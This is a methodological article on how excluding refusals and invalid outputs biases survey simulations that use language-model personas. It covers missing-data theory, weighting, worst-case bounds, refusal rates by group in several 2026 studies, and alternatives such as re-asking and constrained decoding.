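Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 personas answering a question on a scale from 1 to 5. If every output were valid, the 800 personas in group A would average 4 and the 200 in group B would average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. But a random 5% of group A's outputs and a random 60% of group B's are invalid, and dropping them leaves 760 and 80. The researcher compares the sample with 500 people whose answers have a mean of 3.80 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

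| | All 1,000 personas | The 840 valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's share | 20% | 9.5% |
| Mean | 3.60 | 3.81 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Welch's t against the human sample | −3.7 | 0.2 |

The bias formula gives the same shift. E[RY] is 3.20 and E[R] × E[Y] is 0.84 × 3.60 = 3.024. Dividing the difference, 0.176, by 0.84 gives 0.21.

With every answer present, the t-test would have detected that the model's mean is 0.2 points too low. After exclusion, the difference is no longer significant, because most of the model's low answers for group B are gone. The filtered sample also passes an equivalence test, even with a strict margin of 0.1 points, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.10. Exclusion also makes the model look as if it compresses variance. Its answers were originally as spread out as people's, but the ratio of standard deviations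 is now 0.84.

A comparison by group would have caught the error. If people average 4 in group A and 3 in group B, the human mean is 3.80, and the model is right about group A but a full point too low on group B. Even with 80 synthetic and 100 human respondents in group B, that gap is more than eight standard errors. Such uneven losses do occur. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model refused prompts about North Koreans about twice as often as prompts about Americans.

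Excluding invalid outputs can create a false treatment effect in a simulated experiment. Suppose the treatment text makes the model refuse more often in the pattern above, while the control text causes no refusals, and the treatment changes no persona's answer. With 1,000 personas assigned to each condition, the control mean after exclusion is 3.60 and the treatment mean is 3.81. The difference is significant (t ≈ 4.9) but comes entirely from the missing personas. After exclusion, the two conditions are no longer comparable, even though personas were randomly assigned. Similarly, two models with identical answers but different refusal rates would appear to give different answers.

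### Losing whole respondents and whole questions

Researchers lose more data when they drop every respondent with an invalid output than when they drop only the output. Chidichimo and colleagues asked each model to rate nine personality statements for each of 512 simulated people. DeepSeek's model declined to rate one statement, "Tell the truth", for 39 of those people. The refusals are 0.8% of the ratings requested from that model, but an analysis that needs all nine ratings from each person loses 7.6% of the people.

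*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a study of how giving a model a personality in the prompt affects its biases, shows a larger jump from refused questions to dropped questionnaires. In its 15 baseline runs, a LLaMA model refused 37 of 1,500 questions (2.5%). The study calculated a trait score only if at least 14 of the trait's 16 questions had valid answers, and it dropped the whole questionnaire if any trait fell short. This excluded five of the 15 questionnaires (33%). Other long surveys can have the same problem. In a 50-question survey where each answer has a 99% chance of being valid and failures are independent, only about 61% of respondents have complete answers.

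The pre-registered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* avoided this by computing each question's results from all the valid answers to it, so a respondent who was missing on one question still counted on the others. However, it excluded one question from its comparison of demographic differences because every simulated respondent gave the same valid answer, "Never", when asked how often they rode a bicycle, and the standardised scores in that analysis need some variation. This removed the most extreme case of variance compression from an analysis meant to judge the model. Chidichimo and colleagues had the same problem when Google's Gemma gave every respondent the same probability on 28 of 60 weather questions, but they recorded the missing result as a failure of the model.

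### Missing answers and answers that don't exist

Whether a researcher can repair the bias depends on why the outputs are missing. Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, using ideas from a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Data are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the persona or the answer, as when a server fails for a few minutes while requests run in random order. Data are missing at random if the loss depends only on things the researcher has recorded, such as the persona's age. Among personas of the same age, the lost and the kept answers then follow the same distribution. Data are missing not at random if the loss depends on the answer itself, even among identical personas.

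The label "missing at random" is confusing because it can apply even when losses are very uneven. The invented example fits the definition, although group B loses 12 times as large a share as group A. The terminology has also changed over time. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) notes that Rubin's original paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and that several later authors cited Rubin's definition of "missing at random" but stated a different one.

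A simulation can have all three kinds of loss at once. In the loneliness study, several of the outputs the parser rejected indicated low loneliness, so the loss may have depended on the answer. Researchers know which personas produced invalid outputs and can usually read those outputs, whereas survey organisations often know little about the people they failed to reach. By extending their parser's rules, Chidichimo and colleagues recovered 2,179 answers that had counted as invalid, 2,119 of them from Mistral's model.

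The parser had missed those answers, but a refusal may have no underlying answer to recover. Given the statement "Tell the truth", Gemma failed to return a rating in 478 of 512 requests and asked for a phrase to rate instead, apparently because it read the statement as an instruction. In such cases there is no missing rating, so Y in the bias formula is undefined, and the bias is also undefined until the researcher says what the simulation should estimate.

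Drug trials face a similar difficulty, and regulators have written rules for it. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, requires researchers to define the target of estimation, or estimand, before they design the trial. It separates data that researchers failed to collect from values that don't exist, such as a patient's symptoms after death. Applied to synthetic respondents, that separation leads to at least three possible targets:

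| Target | What a refusal is | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The answers the model gives when it answers | Outside the target | Dropping it causes no bias |
| The answers the model would give if it did not refuse | Missing data | The researcher needs an assumption or new outputs |
| Everything the model does with the question | A result | The researcher reports refusals as a category of their own |

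If a researcher defines the target as the answers the model gives when it answers, dropping invalid outputs creates no bias by definition, but the results are harder to compare with people's answers. In the invented example, group B makes up 9.5% of the filtered sample and 20% of the personas, so the filtered mean and the human mean describe different populations. The researcher could instead target the answers the model would give if it did not refuse, but these depend on what would have stopped the refusal. A reworded prompt, a reworded question or a version of the model with less safety training might each produce a different answer. ICH makes the same point about clinical trials, where researchers can imagine many hypothetical scenarios and must specify the one they mean.

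### Out-of-range numbers

An out-of-range output is usually an answer on the wrong scale. Suppose a question uses a scale from 1 to 7, and a model answers as if the scale ran to 10. Of its 100 outputs, sixty are 8s, twenty are 7s and twenty are 6s.

| Treatment | Mean |
|---|---|
| Drop the 8s | 6.5 |
| Clip them (record every 8 as a 7) | 6.8 |
| Rescale all answers from 1–10 to 1–7 | 5.27 |

Rescaling with the formula 1 + (y − 1) × 6/9 turns an 8 into 5.67, a 7 into 5 and a 6 into 4.33. Dropping and clipping both make the model appear to agree strongly, while the rescaled answers show moderate agreement, more than a point lower.

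The exclusion rule flags only the 8s, but the 6s and 7s are just as wrong. A 7 from this model means 7 out of 10, but the researcher records it as the highest possible answer. An out-of-range output, even a rare one, therefore casts doubt on every in-range answer to the same prompt. If the model had returned ninety-five 6s and five 8s, the validity rate would be 95% and the mean after dropping the 8s would be 6.0, but the mean of all 100 answers rescaled to the 7-point scale would be 4.4.

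Rescaling is not a safe default either, because it requires guessing which scale the model used. If the model used a scale from 0 to 10, the first set of answers would have a rescaled mean of 5.44. The 8s alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. They could also be entry errors, such as answers to a different question, as in the ExploraTwin experiment where respondents entered numbers under the wrong items. Reading the outputs and repeating the question with both ends of the scale labeled would give better evidence than any formula.

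Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from 30 countries on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, using two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered once in the first person, as the respondent, and once in the third person, predicting the respondent's answer. About 98% of scheduled responses were usable in three of the four conditions, but only 76% were usable when Llama predicted in the third person, and the losses fell on the questions with wide scales. The surviving answers came from a different mix of questions, so Wang concluded that this condition could not show whether switching from first to third person had an effect.

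Some in-range answers had a problem that no exclusion rule could detect. Most questions gave the scale only as digits, such as "Scale: 0-10", without saying what the ends meant. On some questions where the scale ran in the opposite direction from usual, the models ranked the countries backwards. Naming the ends of the scale in words stopped this.

### Weighting the lost personas back

When the losses depend only on recorded characteristics, the researcher can undo composition bias by weighting each valid answer by 1/v_g, the inverse of its group's validity rate. In the invented example, the weights are 1/0.95 (about 1.05) for group A and 1/0.40 (2.5) for group B. The 760 valid answers from A then count as 800 and the 80 from B as 200, so the weighted mean is (800 × 4 + 200 × 2) / 1,000 = 3.60. The standard deviation returns to 1.00, and the t-test detects the error again.

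The method uses each remaining respondent to represent similar ones who are missing. *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* illustrates it with six students, two of whom have no recorded age. One of those two is a woman who has already graduated. Only one other student is a woman who has graduated, and her age is recorded. She counts twice because half of the pair has complete data.

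Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because a few answers count more toward the estimate. By a standard approximation, the 840 weighted answers in the example hold as much information as about 745 unweighted ones. Weighting is simpler than the main alternative, multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, explain that weighting requires only a model of who has complete data, while imputation requires a model of the missing answers. Imputation generally uses the data more efficiently. With either method, an inadequate model can cause serious bias when much of the data is missing.

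Weighting can't correct for selection within a persona. Suppose a persona would agree with a statement in 50 of 100 runs and disagree in 50. The model tends to add an explanation when it disagrees, which leads a strict parser to reject 40 of the 50 disagreements. That leaves 60 valid outputs, of which 50, or 83%, are agreements. The persona's validity rate is 60%, so each valid output gets a weight of 1.67. Because the weights are all equal, agreement is still 83% after weighting.

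In human surveys, weighting can correct for differences in who responds, but not always. The National Research Council describes a US survey of adult education in which women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex resolved the problem. In surveys about volunteering, conventional weights can't correct the bias, because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. Volunteers are therefore overrepresented even among people of the same age, sex and education.

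The researcher knows the full prompt behind each synthetic respondent, so personas with the same prompt cannot differ in a hidden trait such as willingness to volunteer. In principle, weights based on each persona's own validity rate therefore remove all composition bias. A study with one output per persona observes a rate of only 0 or 1 for each, so the researcher must run each persona many times or pool similar personas to estimate the rates. If the pools are too broad, some composition bias remains within them.

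The method fails if a group has no valid outputs, because its weight would be 1/0. If group B had lost all 200 outputs, the sample would have a mean of 4.0 and no information about B. Merging B with A to obtain a weight would keep the mean at 4.0, but this assumes B would have answered as A did. Without that assumption, B's mean could be anything from 1 to 5, so the mean for all 1,000 personas could be from 3.4 to 4.2. Having very few valid outputs is almost as bad. If B had 2 valid outputs out of 200, each would have a weight of 100, and those two answers would determine a fifth of the estimate.

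Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, identify two further problems with weighting. First, weights from the full sample can distort the results for a subgroup. If a subgroup lost no answers, its mean is already correct, yet weights based on the overall response rates will usually change it. A researcher who studies a subgroup therefore needs validity rates calculated within that subgroup. Second, agreement between weighted and unweighted results, a common reassurance, does not show that the losses were harmless. If the characteristics used to build the weights are unrelated to the answers, weighting changes nothing, whatever the missing answers were.

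### Worst-case bounds

Weighting relies on an assumption that the data can't test, namely that missing and observed answers are alike within each group. A researcher who doesn't want to make it can calculate the range of means that the missing answers permit. If the scale runs from L to U, the valid answers have mean m and the validity rate is v, then

v m + (1 − v) L ≤ full mean ≤ v m + (1 − v) U

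The lower limit is the mean if every missing answer was the lowest on the scale, and the upper limit is the mean if every one was the highest. In the invented example, v is 0.84 and m is 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the full mean lies between 3.36 and 4.00. This range includes both the true value of 3.60 and the human mean of 3.80. But it extends 0.44 points below the human mean, so the researcher can't claim that the model's mean is within 0.2 points of it.

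The width of the range is (1 − v)(U − L), which here is 0.64. Group A's mean must lie between 3.85 and 4.05, and group B's between 1.4 and 3.8. About three quarters of the overall width comes from group B, although it makes up only a fifth of the personas.

Horowitz and Manski traced such bounds back to a 1954 review of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, and noted that later survey researchers had neglected them. Their own example used employment status in 1991 from a US study that had followed young people since 1979. Of the 5,556 people whose status was known, 78.0% had jobs. Status was missing for the other 18.4% of the original sample of 6,812, so the true share with jobs could be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Sampling error on each limit was about 1 percentage point, far smaller than the uncertainty due to missing data.

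They also used the bounds to check the study's official weights, which gave an employment rate of 79.6%. That rate is right only if 86.7% of the missing people had jobs, but other research had found that people who dropped out of the study were less likely to be employed. The same check works for a simulation. In the invented example, the weighted mean of 3.60 is right only if the 160 lost outputs averaged 2.5, and the researcher can judge whether that is plausible, for instance by reading a sample of them.

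Chidichimo and colleagues apply such bounds to synthetic respondents. They tested whether giving a model more information about a person, such as the person's self-description, improved its predictions of that person's answers. They scored each prediction's error from 0 to 1. For the main results, they compared two kinds of prompt only on questions where both produced valid answers. They then repeated the analysis on every question, letting each missing error take any value from 0 to 1 and allowing for sampling error.

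Of the 270 comparisons, 117 showed a clear difference in the main analysis. Fifteen of these became uncertain when the missing answers were allowed to take any value. For example, Mistral's predictions were worse with extra information in the main analysis, but the wider range of possible effects included no change. The larger improvements, such as those for Gemini and Claude when they received earlier survey answers and a summary of the self-description, remained clear. The ranges were narrow enough to be useful because at least 86.6% of the answers were available in every comparison.

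The bounds assume that the valid answers are correct, so they don't account for a misread scale. In the example of ninety-five 6s and five 8s, the bounds run from 5.75 to 6.05, far above the rescaled mean of 4.4. They also become uninformative when few outputs are valid. For Gemma's ratings of "Tell the truth", where 34 of 512 requests produced a rating, the bounds would span 93% of the scale.

### When exclusion is harmless

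Excluding invalid outputs matters little if the worst-case bounds are narrow compared with the error that the study can tolerate. *Machine individuality* (2026), in which many models rated words on 14 measures, discarded unparseable and out-of-range ratings. Fewer than 3% of the ratings were invalid on any measure, and the average was under 0.5%. On a seven-point scale, dropping 0.5% of ratings can't move the mean by more than 0.03 points, and dropping 3% can't move it by more than 0.18. These limits apply to the overall mean. A study that reports results by group also needs validity rates by group, because every response from a group that makes up 1% of the sample could be invalid while the overall validity rate was still 99%.

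Dropping invalid outputs does not bias the mean if the covariance between validity and the answer is zero, however many outputs are lost. Random technical failures meet this condition and only make the sample smaller. Uneven losses between groups that answer alike also meet it. If group B had averaged 4, as group A does, losing 60% of its outputs would not have changed the mean. Exclusion also does not bias results within a group when the losses inside that group are random. In the invented example, the two groups still average 4 and 2 after exclusion, so the gap between them is still correct, though the estimate for group B is less precise.

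Researchers can sometimes check whether excluded respondents differ from the rest by comparing the two groups on data available for both. Chidichimo and colleagues excluded 82 of 512 people because the summaries of their self-descriptions failed an accuracy check. The models had also predicted the excluded people's answers from other information, such as demographics alone, so the researchers could compare prediction errors between the two groups. The average errors differed by between −0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the confidence intervals included zero. This suggests that the excluded people were not much harder to simulate, but it can't show how well the summaries would have worked for them.

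## Which synthetic respondents disappear when refusals are dropped

Dropping invalid outputs biases a result when the personas that produced them would have answered differently from the rest, so researchers need to know which personas those are. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of abortion stigma.

### A questionnaire that one model kept refusing

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, gave language models a 20-item questionnaire for women who have had an abortion. It measures how harshly they judge themselves, how much they worry about other people's judgment, how isolated they feel and how many people around them condemn abortion. The human benchmark was a sample of 627 women from US clinics. The original paper on this sample published separate shares for age, race, education, religion, religiosity, reproductive history and time since the abortion,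 but not how these characteristics combined, so Sharma and colleagues built 627 personas that match the separate shares.

The study ran six models three times per persona and dropped one, Gemma 3 4B, because its answers about community condemnation barely varied between personas and its answers about self-judgment were inconsistent with one another. The main results therefore omit a clear case of variance compression.

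Of the five remaining models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 3.1 70B and the open model OSS-20B never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 52, 64 and 55 of the 627 personas in its three runs (8.3% to 10.2%). Across all five models, there were 171 refusals in 9,405 questionnaires, or 1.8%. Reporting only this pooled rate would obscure the much higher rate for Llama 3.1 8B.

Refusal rates differed widely between groups. For each characteristic, the table gives the share of personas that Llama 3.1 8B refused in at least one of the three runs, for the most and least refused groups. The last column gives Cramér's V between refusal and that characteristic.

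| Characteristic | Most refused | Least refused | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | No high-school diploma, 61.2% | Some college, 4.2% | 0.46 |
| Race | "Other", 75.0% | White, 8.1% | 0.42 |
| Religiosity | Very religious, 42.6% | Somewhat religious, 7.8% | 0.37 |
| Age | 15 to 18, 60.0% | 19 to 24, 6.6% | 0.36 |

These four factors overlap. One common type of refusal message cited the involvement of a minor, which probably explains much of the age gap. It may also explain part of the education gap, because in Sharma and colleagues' study no teenage persona had a degree and at most seven of the 35 had some college education. Other messages cited the topic itself or answer options that stigmatize women. The 75% for "Other" is harder to explain. The prompt puts the race label directly before the word "woman", so these personas may have received a description as odd as "a Other woman".

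### What dropping and averaging assume

Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 personas (17.1%). Sharma and colleagues dropped the 17 personas it refused in all three runs and averaged the valid runs of the other 90, leaving 610 personas overall. The totals imply that 60 of the 90 had two valid runs and 30 had one.

Averaging by persona in effect weights each valid run by the inverse of that persona's validity rate, so it largely preserves the mix of personas. It assumes that a refused run would have produced answers like those in the persona's valid runs. It also gives a score based on one run the same weight as a score based on three. This matters little here because repeated answers probably differed little at a temperature of 0.1, but it would add noise at higher temperatures.

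Dropping the 17 assumes that they would have answered like the remaining personas, and no output from the model can support this. The published table by group counts all 107 personas with at least one refusal, so it doesn't show which groups the 17 came from. They were not a random draw, because if every run had carried the same 9% risk of refusal, we would expect fewer than one of the 627 personas to have three refusals.

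The result also depends heavily on the exclusion rule. Dropping every persona with any refusal would have left 520. Personas without a high-school diploma would have fallen from 49 to 19, or from 7.8% to 3.7% of the sample, and the "Other" group from 40 to 10. A design with a single run per persona, which is common, would have lost between 52 and 64 personas.

One model's loss can accurately be reported as 2.7% of personas, 9.1% of runs or 17.1% of personas, but none of these figures shows that the model refused at least once for three quarters of the personas in one group. Sharma and colleagues point out that the refusals fell mainly on personas with several markers of social vulnerability, whose experience of stigma the questionnaire is meant to measure.

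### Refusals by topic, ideology and race

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for newer models on a much larger scale. The study tested whether a model's political answers shift towards the user's views. In one part, the researchers put a short biography before questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The 2,700 biographies varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education.

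These biographies describe the model's user, not a respondent for it to simulate, although an appendix calls them "simulated personas". A typical one begins "I am a Black man in my 40s" and is followed by a question about what the model itself favors. A refusal means that the model declined to give a user its opinion, a behavior some developers may want. These refusal rates therefore can't be applied to survey simulation, but they show that a few words about a person can change how often a model answers.

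Five of the models refused at least 1% of these prompts on the first attempt:

| Model | All prompts | Most refused topic | Conservative / neutral / liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Gaza, 59% | 34.6% / 33.3% / 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Abortion, 72% | 25.5% / 11.9% / 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Abortion, 23% | 13.5% / 7.0% / 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Abortion, 30% | Less than 5 points apart |
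| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Abortion, 17% | Less than 5 points apart |

Where ideology made a clear difference, models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones. The patterns for topic and race varied by model, so a researcher can't predict from one model's refusals which groups will be missing from another's data. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of prompts on abortion but only 4.5% on Gaza, the topic that Llama 3.1 8B refused most. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often, at 43%, against 25% to 31% for every other group. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 4 Scout refused White users most often.

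Counting only refusals can understate how much data is lost and hide differences by ideology. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused only 5.4% of prompts, with little difference by ideology, but 41% of prompts had no usable rating even after repeated attempts. Most of the replies without a rating were general overviews of the issue that never chose an option. Ratings were missing for 47% of the prompts from conservative users and 37% of those from liberal users.

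Macmillan-Scott and colleagues then checked whether the losses distorted their main result, the gap between the answers that liberal and conservative users receive. They compared only pairs of prompts that differed solely in ideology and both had usable answers. This narrowed the gap from 0.62 to 0.58 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 1.06 to 0.90 for Gemini, which they excluded from the analysis. Matching keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out the prompts that the model would not answer. When the missing answers could take any value, the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 ranged from −0.05 to 1.15, so even its direction was uncertain.

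### Similar personas, different refusal rates

Earlier models had the same problem. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, assigned 162 personas to seven models with the instruction "You are a" followed by a label, so in this study the model did play the person described. The tasks included attitude questionnaires, which are close to surveys. They also used 30 versions of "helpful assistant" to measure the effect of wording alone.

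Models refused at different rates for labels that describe nearly the same people. Averaged over all tasks, Google's Gemma 7B refused 28.7% of prompts for "black person" and 3.0% for "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse prompts for "black person" as for "african-american person", and three times as likely for "homosexual person" as for "gay person". Researchers who simulate the same population under different labels could therefore lose very different shares of their respondents when they drop refusals.

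Later in 2024, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues, in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, asked four models with 36 personas whether various behaviors were socially acceptable in different countries. GPT-4o mini refused nothing. On one collection of thousands of questions, Gemma 2 refused most often as a transgender man, 53 times, compared with 24 times as a White person. Both are tiny shares of the collection.

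Their method also shows how hard it is to count refusals. Like Luz de Araujo and Roth, they searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals, including "sorry" and "don't". One reply they list as a refusal was "I don't know much about fancy stuff like traditions". The model could have been playing an uneducated character, and a survey would record the same answer from a real person as "don't know".

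### Refusals of other requests

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested how often models refuse to write harmful text about 41 demographic groups, using the same 800 requests for each group. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim, and least often when it was American, Canadian or French, or simply men or women. Refusing these requests protects the group, so a low rate is the failure, whereas dropping a refusal from a survey simulation removes one of the group's respondents from the data. The two refusal rates need not agree for any group, because one depends on the target of the request and the other on the character the model plays.

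In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, mostly because they treated the descriptions as too graphic. Explicit language and African American English, even when it was not derogatory, also often triggered refusals. The study has no synthetic respondents, so it doesn't give a refusal rate for them, but it does show that refusals can cost researchers the most relevant material on a sensitive topic.

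### Many models refuse almost nothing

Refusals are rare in many simulations. The loneliness study recorded none in 9,000 draws from three 2026 models, although its other invalid outputs clustered in a few cells. Even on politically contentious questions, every open model in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' biography test except the two Llama models refused less than 1% of prompts on the first attempt. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), in which models rated texts from the viewpoint of described people, reports refusal rates below 0.11% on all five tasks for Qwen 2.5 7B. Its highest rate was 4.01%, for Llama 3.2 3B on toxic texts.

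Losses can still be very large for a particular model and topic. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) reports the number of invalid responses from five models on Zuobiao, a Chinese survey of political attitudes that covers five topics. Three of the models, including DeepSeek-V3, had none on any topic. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, had 1,618 on capitalism and 48 on traditionalism, and in its worst case 99.6% of its responses were invalid. GPT-4o had none on capitalism and 183 on traditionalism. These figures include every kind of invalid response, so some of R1's may be formatting errors rather than refusals.

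Whether a model answers can depend as much on the experimental condition as on the topic. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave no answer in conditions about fracking, Claude 3 Haiku in conditions about carbon nanotubes, and Mistral's 8x7B model when the text mentioned political parties. In one of the replicated experiments, the missing answers followed no clear pattern. When missing answers do vary by condition, dropping them can create a false treatment effect.

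Dropping refusals sometimes removes a whole model from a comparison. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favorably voters viewed the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and left a model out of any comparison for which it gave no usable percentages. Claude 3 Haiku refused to make a prediction for Kamala Harris but made one for Donald Trump. The paper warns that the remaining models may be a selected group, more likely than others to give confident figures.

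The 2026 evidence only partly supports the idea that refusals are becoming rarer as models improve. Llama 4 Scout refused far less often than Llama 3.1 8B in the biography test, but it is also a much larger model. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, refused more than twice as often as Llama 4 Scout. The tasks also differ. Refusal rates of zero occur mostly when the model is told to play or predict someone else, while the high rates for new models occur when the model is asked for its own view on a contested issue.

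### The answers that remain

A model that never refuses may still answer differently because of its safety training. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with language models, argues that safety-tuned models often suppress the partisan, hostile or unconventional behavior that real people show. It distinguishes this from the tendency towards typical answers that models learn from their training text. If the review is right, dropping refusals removes only the visible effects of safety training, because the toned-down answers count as valid and stay in the data.

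*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. Its human data came from the Pew Research Center's regular survey panel. The paper concludes that base models are better suited to simulations that generate respondents' answers as text. This is consistent with SimBench's finding that instruction tuning helped on questions where people agree and hurt on questions where they are divided.

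Neither result isolates the effect of safety training, because turning a base model into an assistant changes many things at once. Measuring that effect would require giving the same personas and questions to versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

The abortion study shows that valid answers can still form an implausible pattern. One question asked whether the woman had ever withheld information about her abortion from someone close to her. In the human sample, 36% answered "never", but none of the five models gave that answer for any persona. This includes the four models that refused nothing and had a validity rate of 100%. Safety training may or may not be the cause.

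### Checking validity by group

As soon as the parser has run, the researcher can check for uneven losses by tabulating valid and invalid outputs, once by persona group and once by question. The researcher then runs a chi-squared test on each table and calculates Cramér's V.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, 107 of 627 personas had a refusal. If the rate had been the same for every education group, each would have had 17.1%.

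| Education | Personas | With a refusal | Expected at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 49 | 30 | 8.4 |
| High school | 115 | 40 | 19.6 |
| Some college | 330 | 14 | 56.3 |
| College degree | 133 | 23 | 22.7 |

Summing (O − E)²/E over these four cells and the four matching cells for personas without a refusal gives a chi-squared statistic of 131.4, above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. Cramér's V is √(131.4/627), or 0.46.

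Studies should report each group's refusal rate alongside Cramér's V, because V can be modest even when the rates differ greatly. Llama 4 Scout refused conservative users more than four times as often as liberal ones, but V across the three ideology groups is only about 0.16 because most prompts in every group received an answer. With about 300,000 prompts, the chi-squared test would be significant even for a trivial difference.

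Three runs of one persona are not independent observations, so the table above counts each persona once. The choice of unit can change results sharply. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), three kinds of user asked models for their opinions on 38 topics. Llama 4 Maverick refused all three users on only 7.9% of the topics but refused in 29.8% of conversations, because it often refused one user and answered another on the same topic.

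Small groups need a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among the personas. For example, if the researcher tested only the 17 personas that never answered, the expected number in the "Other" race group would be about one, too few for the standard test to give a reliable p-value.

The table should cover every invalid output, with a separate column for refusals, or it will leave out losses like Gemini's. In an experiment, it also needs a column for the condition. Characteristics that overlap, such as age and education in the abortion study, need a table of their combinations, though each cell soon contains few respondents. A table by question is useful only if the model answers questions separately. In the abortion study, each reply covered all 20 items, so a refusal removed the whole questionnaire.

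The check has to come before the comparison with human data, because a researcher who has already seen the results could keep either 610 or 520 personas depending on which sample matches that data better.

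## Alternatives to dropping: asking again, restricting the output and scoring free text

Instead of dropping invalid outputs, a researcher can repeat the request until the model gives a valid answer, block invalid answers while the model writes, read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, or let the model write freely and score the text afterwards. Each method fills the gaps in the data from a different distribution, so the same model with the same personas can give different results.

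### Asking again

The simplest alternative is to send the same prompt until the parser accepts a reply, which statisticians call rejection sampling. The prompt doesn't change, and every persona ends up with one valid answer. Within a persona, that answer follows the model's distribution conditional on validity, exactly as after dropping, but the mix of personas stays as designed. The expected share of option k in the sample is

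Σ_g π_g q_gk

where π_g is persona g's share of the requested sample and q_gk is the share of its valid outputs that choose k. The validity rates have disappeared from the formula, so composition bias disappears too. In the invented example with groups A and B, where dropping moved the mean from 3.60 to 3.81, asking again moves it back to 3.60.

A persona with validity rate v needs 1/v requests on average to get a valid answer. Group A's 800 personas need about 842 requests and group B's 200 need 500, for a total of about 1,340 instead of 1,000. Weighting by inverse validity rates gives the same expected shares without extra requests, but asking again adds new answers instead of counting a few existing ones several times.

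Limiting the number of attempts brings back some of the bias. With at most three attempts, 22% (0.6³) of group B's personas still have no answer, compared with almost none of group A's, so B makes up 16% of the sample instead of 20%. At a temperature near zero, repeated requests tend to return the same refusal. Changing the prompt after a failure, for example by adding "you must choose a number", shifts the distribution of answers, but only for the personas that failed the first time.

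Asking again also does not correct selection within a persona. For the persona whose disagreements a strict parser mostly rejects, 83% of the accepted answers are still agreements, however often the researcher asks.

How invalid answers are handled hardly matters when almost every answer is valid. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) simulated answers to the European Social Survey and treated replies that matched no option as missing. The prompt asked for the exact wording of one option. The parser accepted an exact match, a match after removing a leading number, or an unambiguous shortened option of at least ten characters. It recorded 209,982 of 210,000 answers from Gemini and 209,999 of 210,000 from GPT-5-mini.

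### Blocking invalid tokens

In constrained decoding, the researcher supplies the prompt and a formal description of the permitted answers, such as a list of options. Before drawing each token, the software assigns zero probability to every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Every completed output is valid, and each persona needs only one request. But the resulting distribution can be very different from that of rejection sampling.

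Suppose a question has two options, "Agree" and "Not sure". When the model writes freely, 40 out of 100 replies are "Agree", 6 are "Not sure" and 54 are refusals, such as "Not something I can comment on". The refusals all begin with "Not", so 60% of the replies begin with that word.

Rejection sampling keeps only valid replies, so 40/46, or 87%, of the answers are "Agree". Constrained decoding allows both "Agree" and "Not" at the first step, because both can begin a permitted answer, so the model still produces "Not" 60% of the time. The only token permitted after "Not" is "sure", so every refusal becomes "Not sure", and the answers are 40% "Agree" and 60% "Not sure".

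The general formula shows where the difference comes from. If P(w) is the probability of the answer w in free generation, and Z_i is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i, constrained decoding produces w with probability

P(w) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

Rejection sampling divides every valid answer's probability by the same number, the validity rate. Constrained decoding divides each answer's probability by the product of Z over that answer's steps, where Z is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens at a step. This inflates answers that pass through a step where the model would usually have written something else. For "Not sure", Z is 0.1 at the second step, so its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.60.

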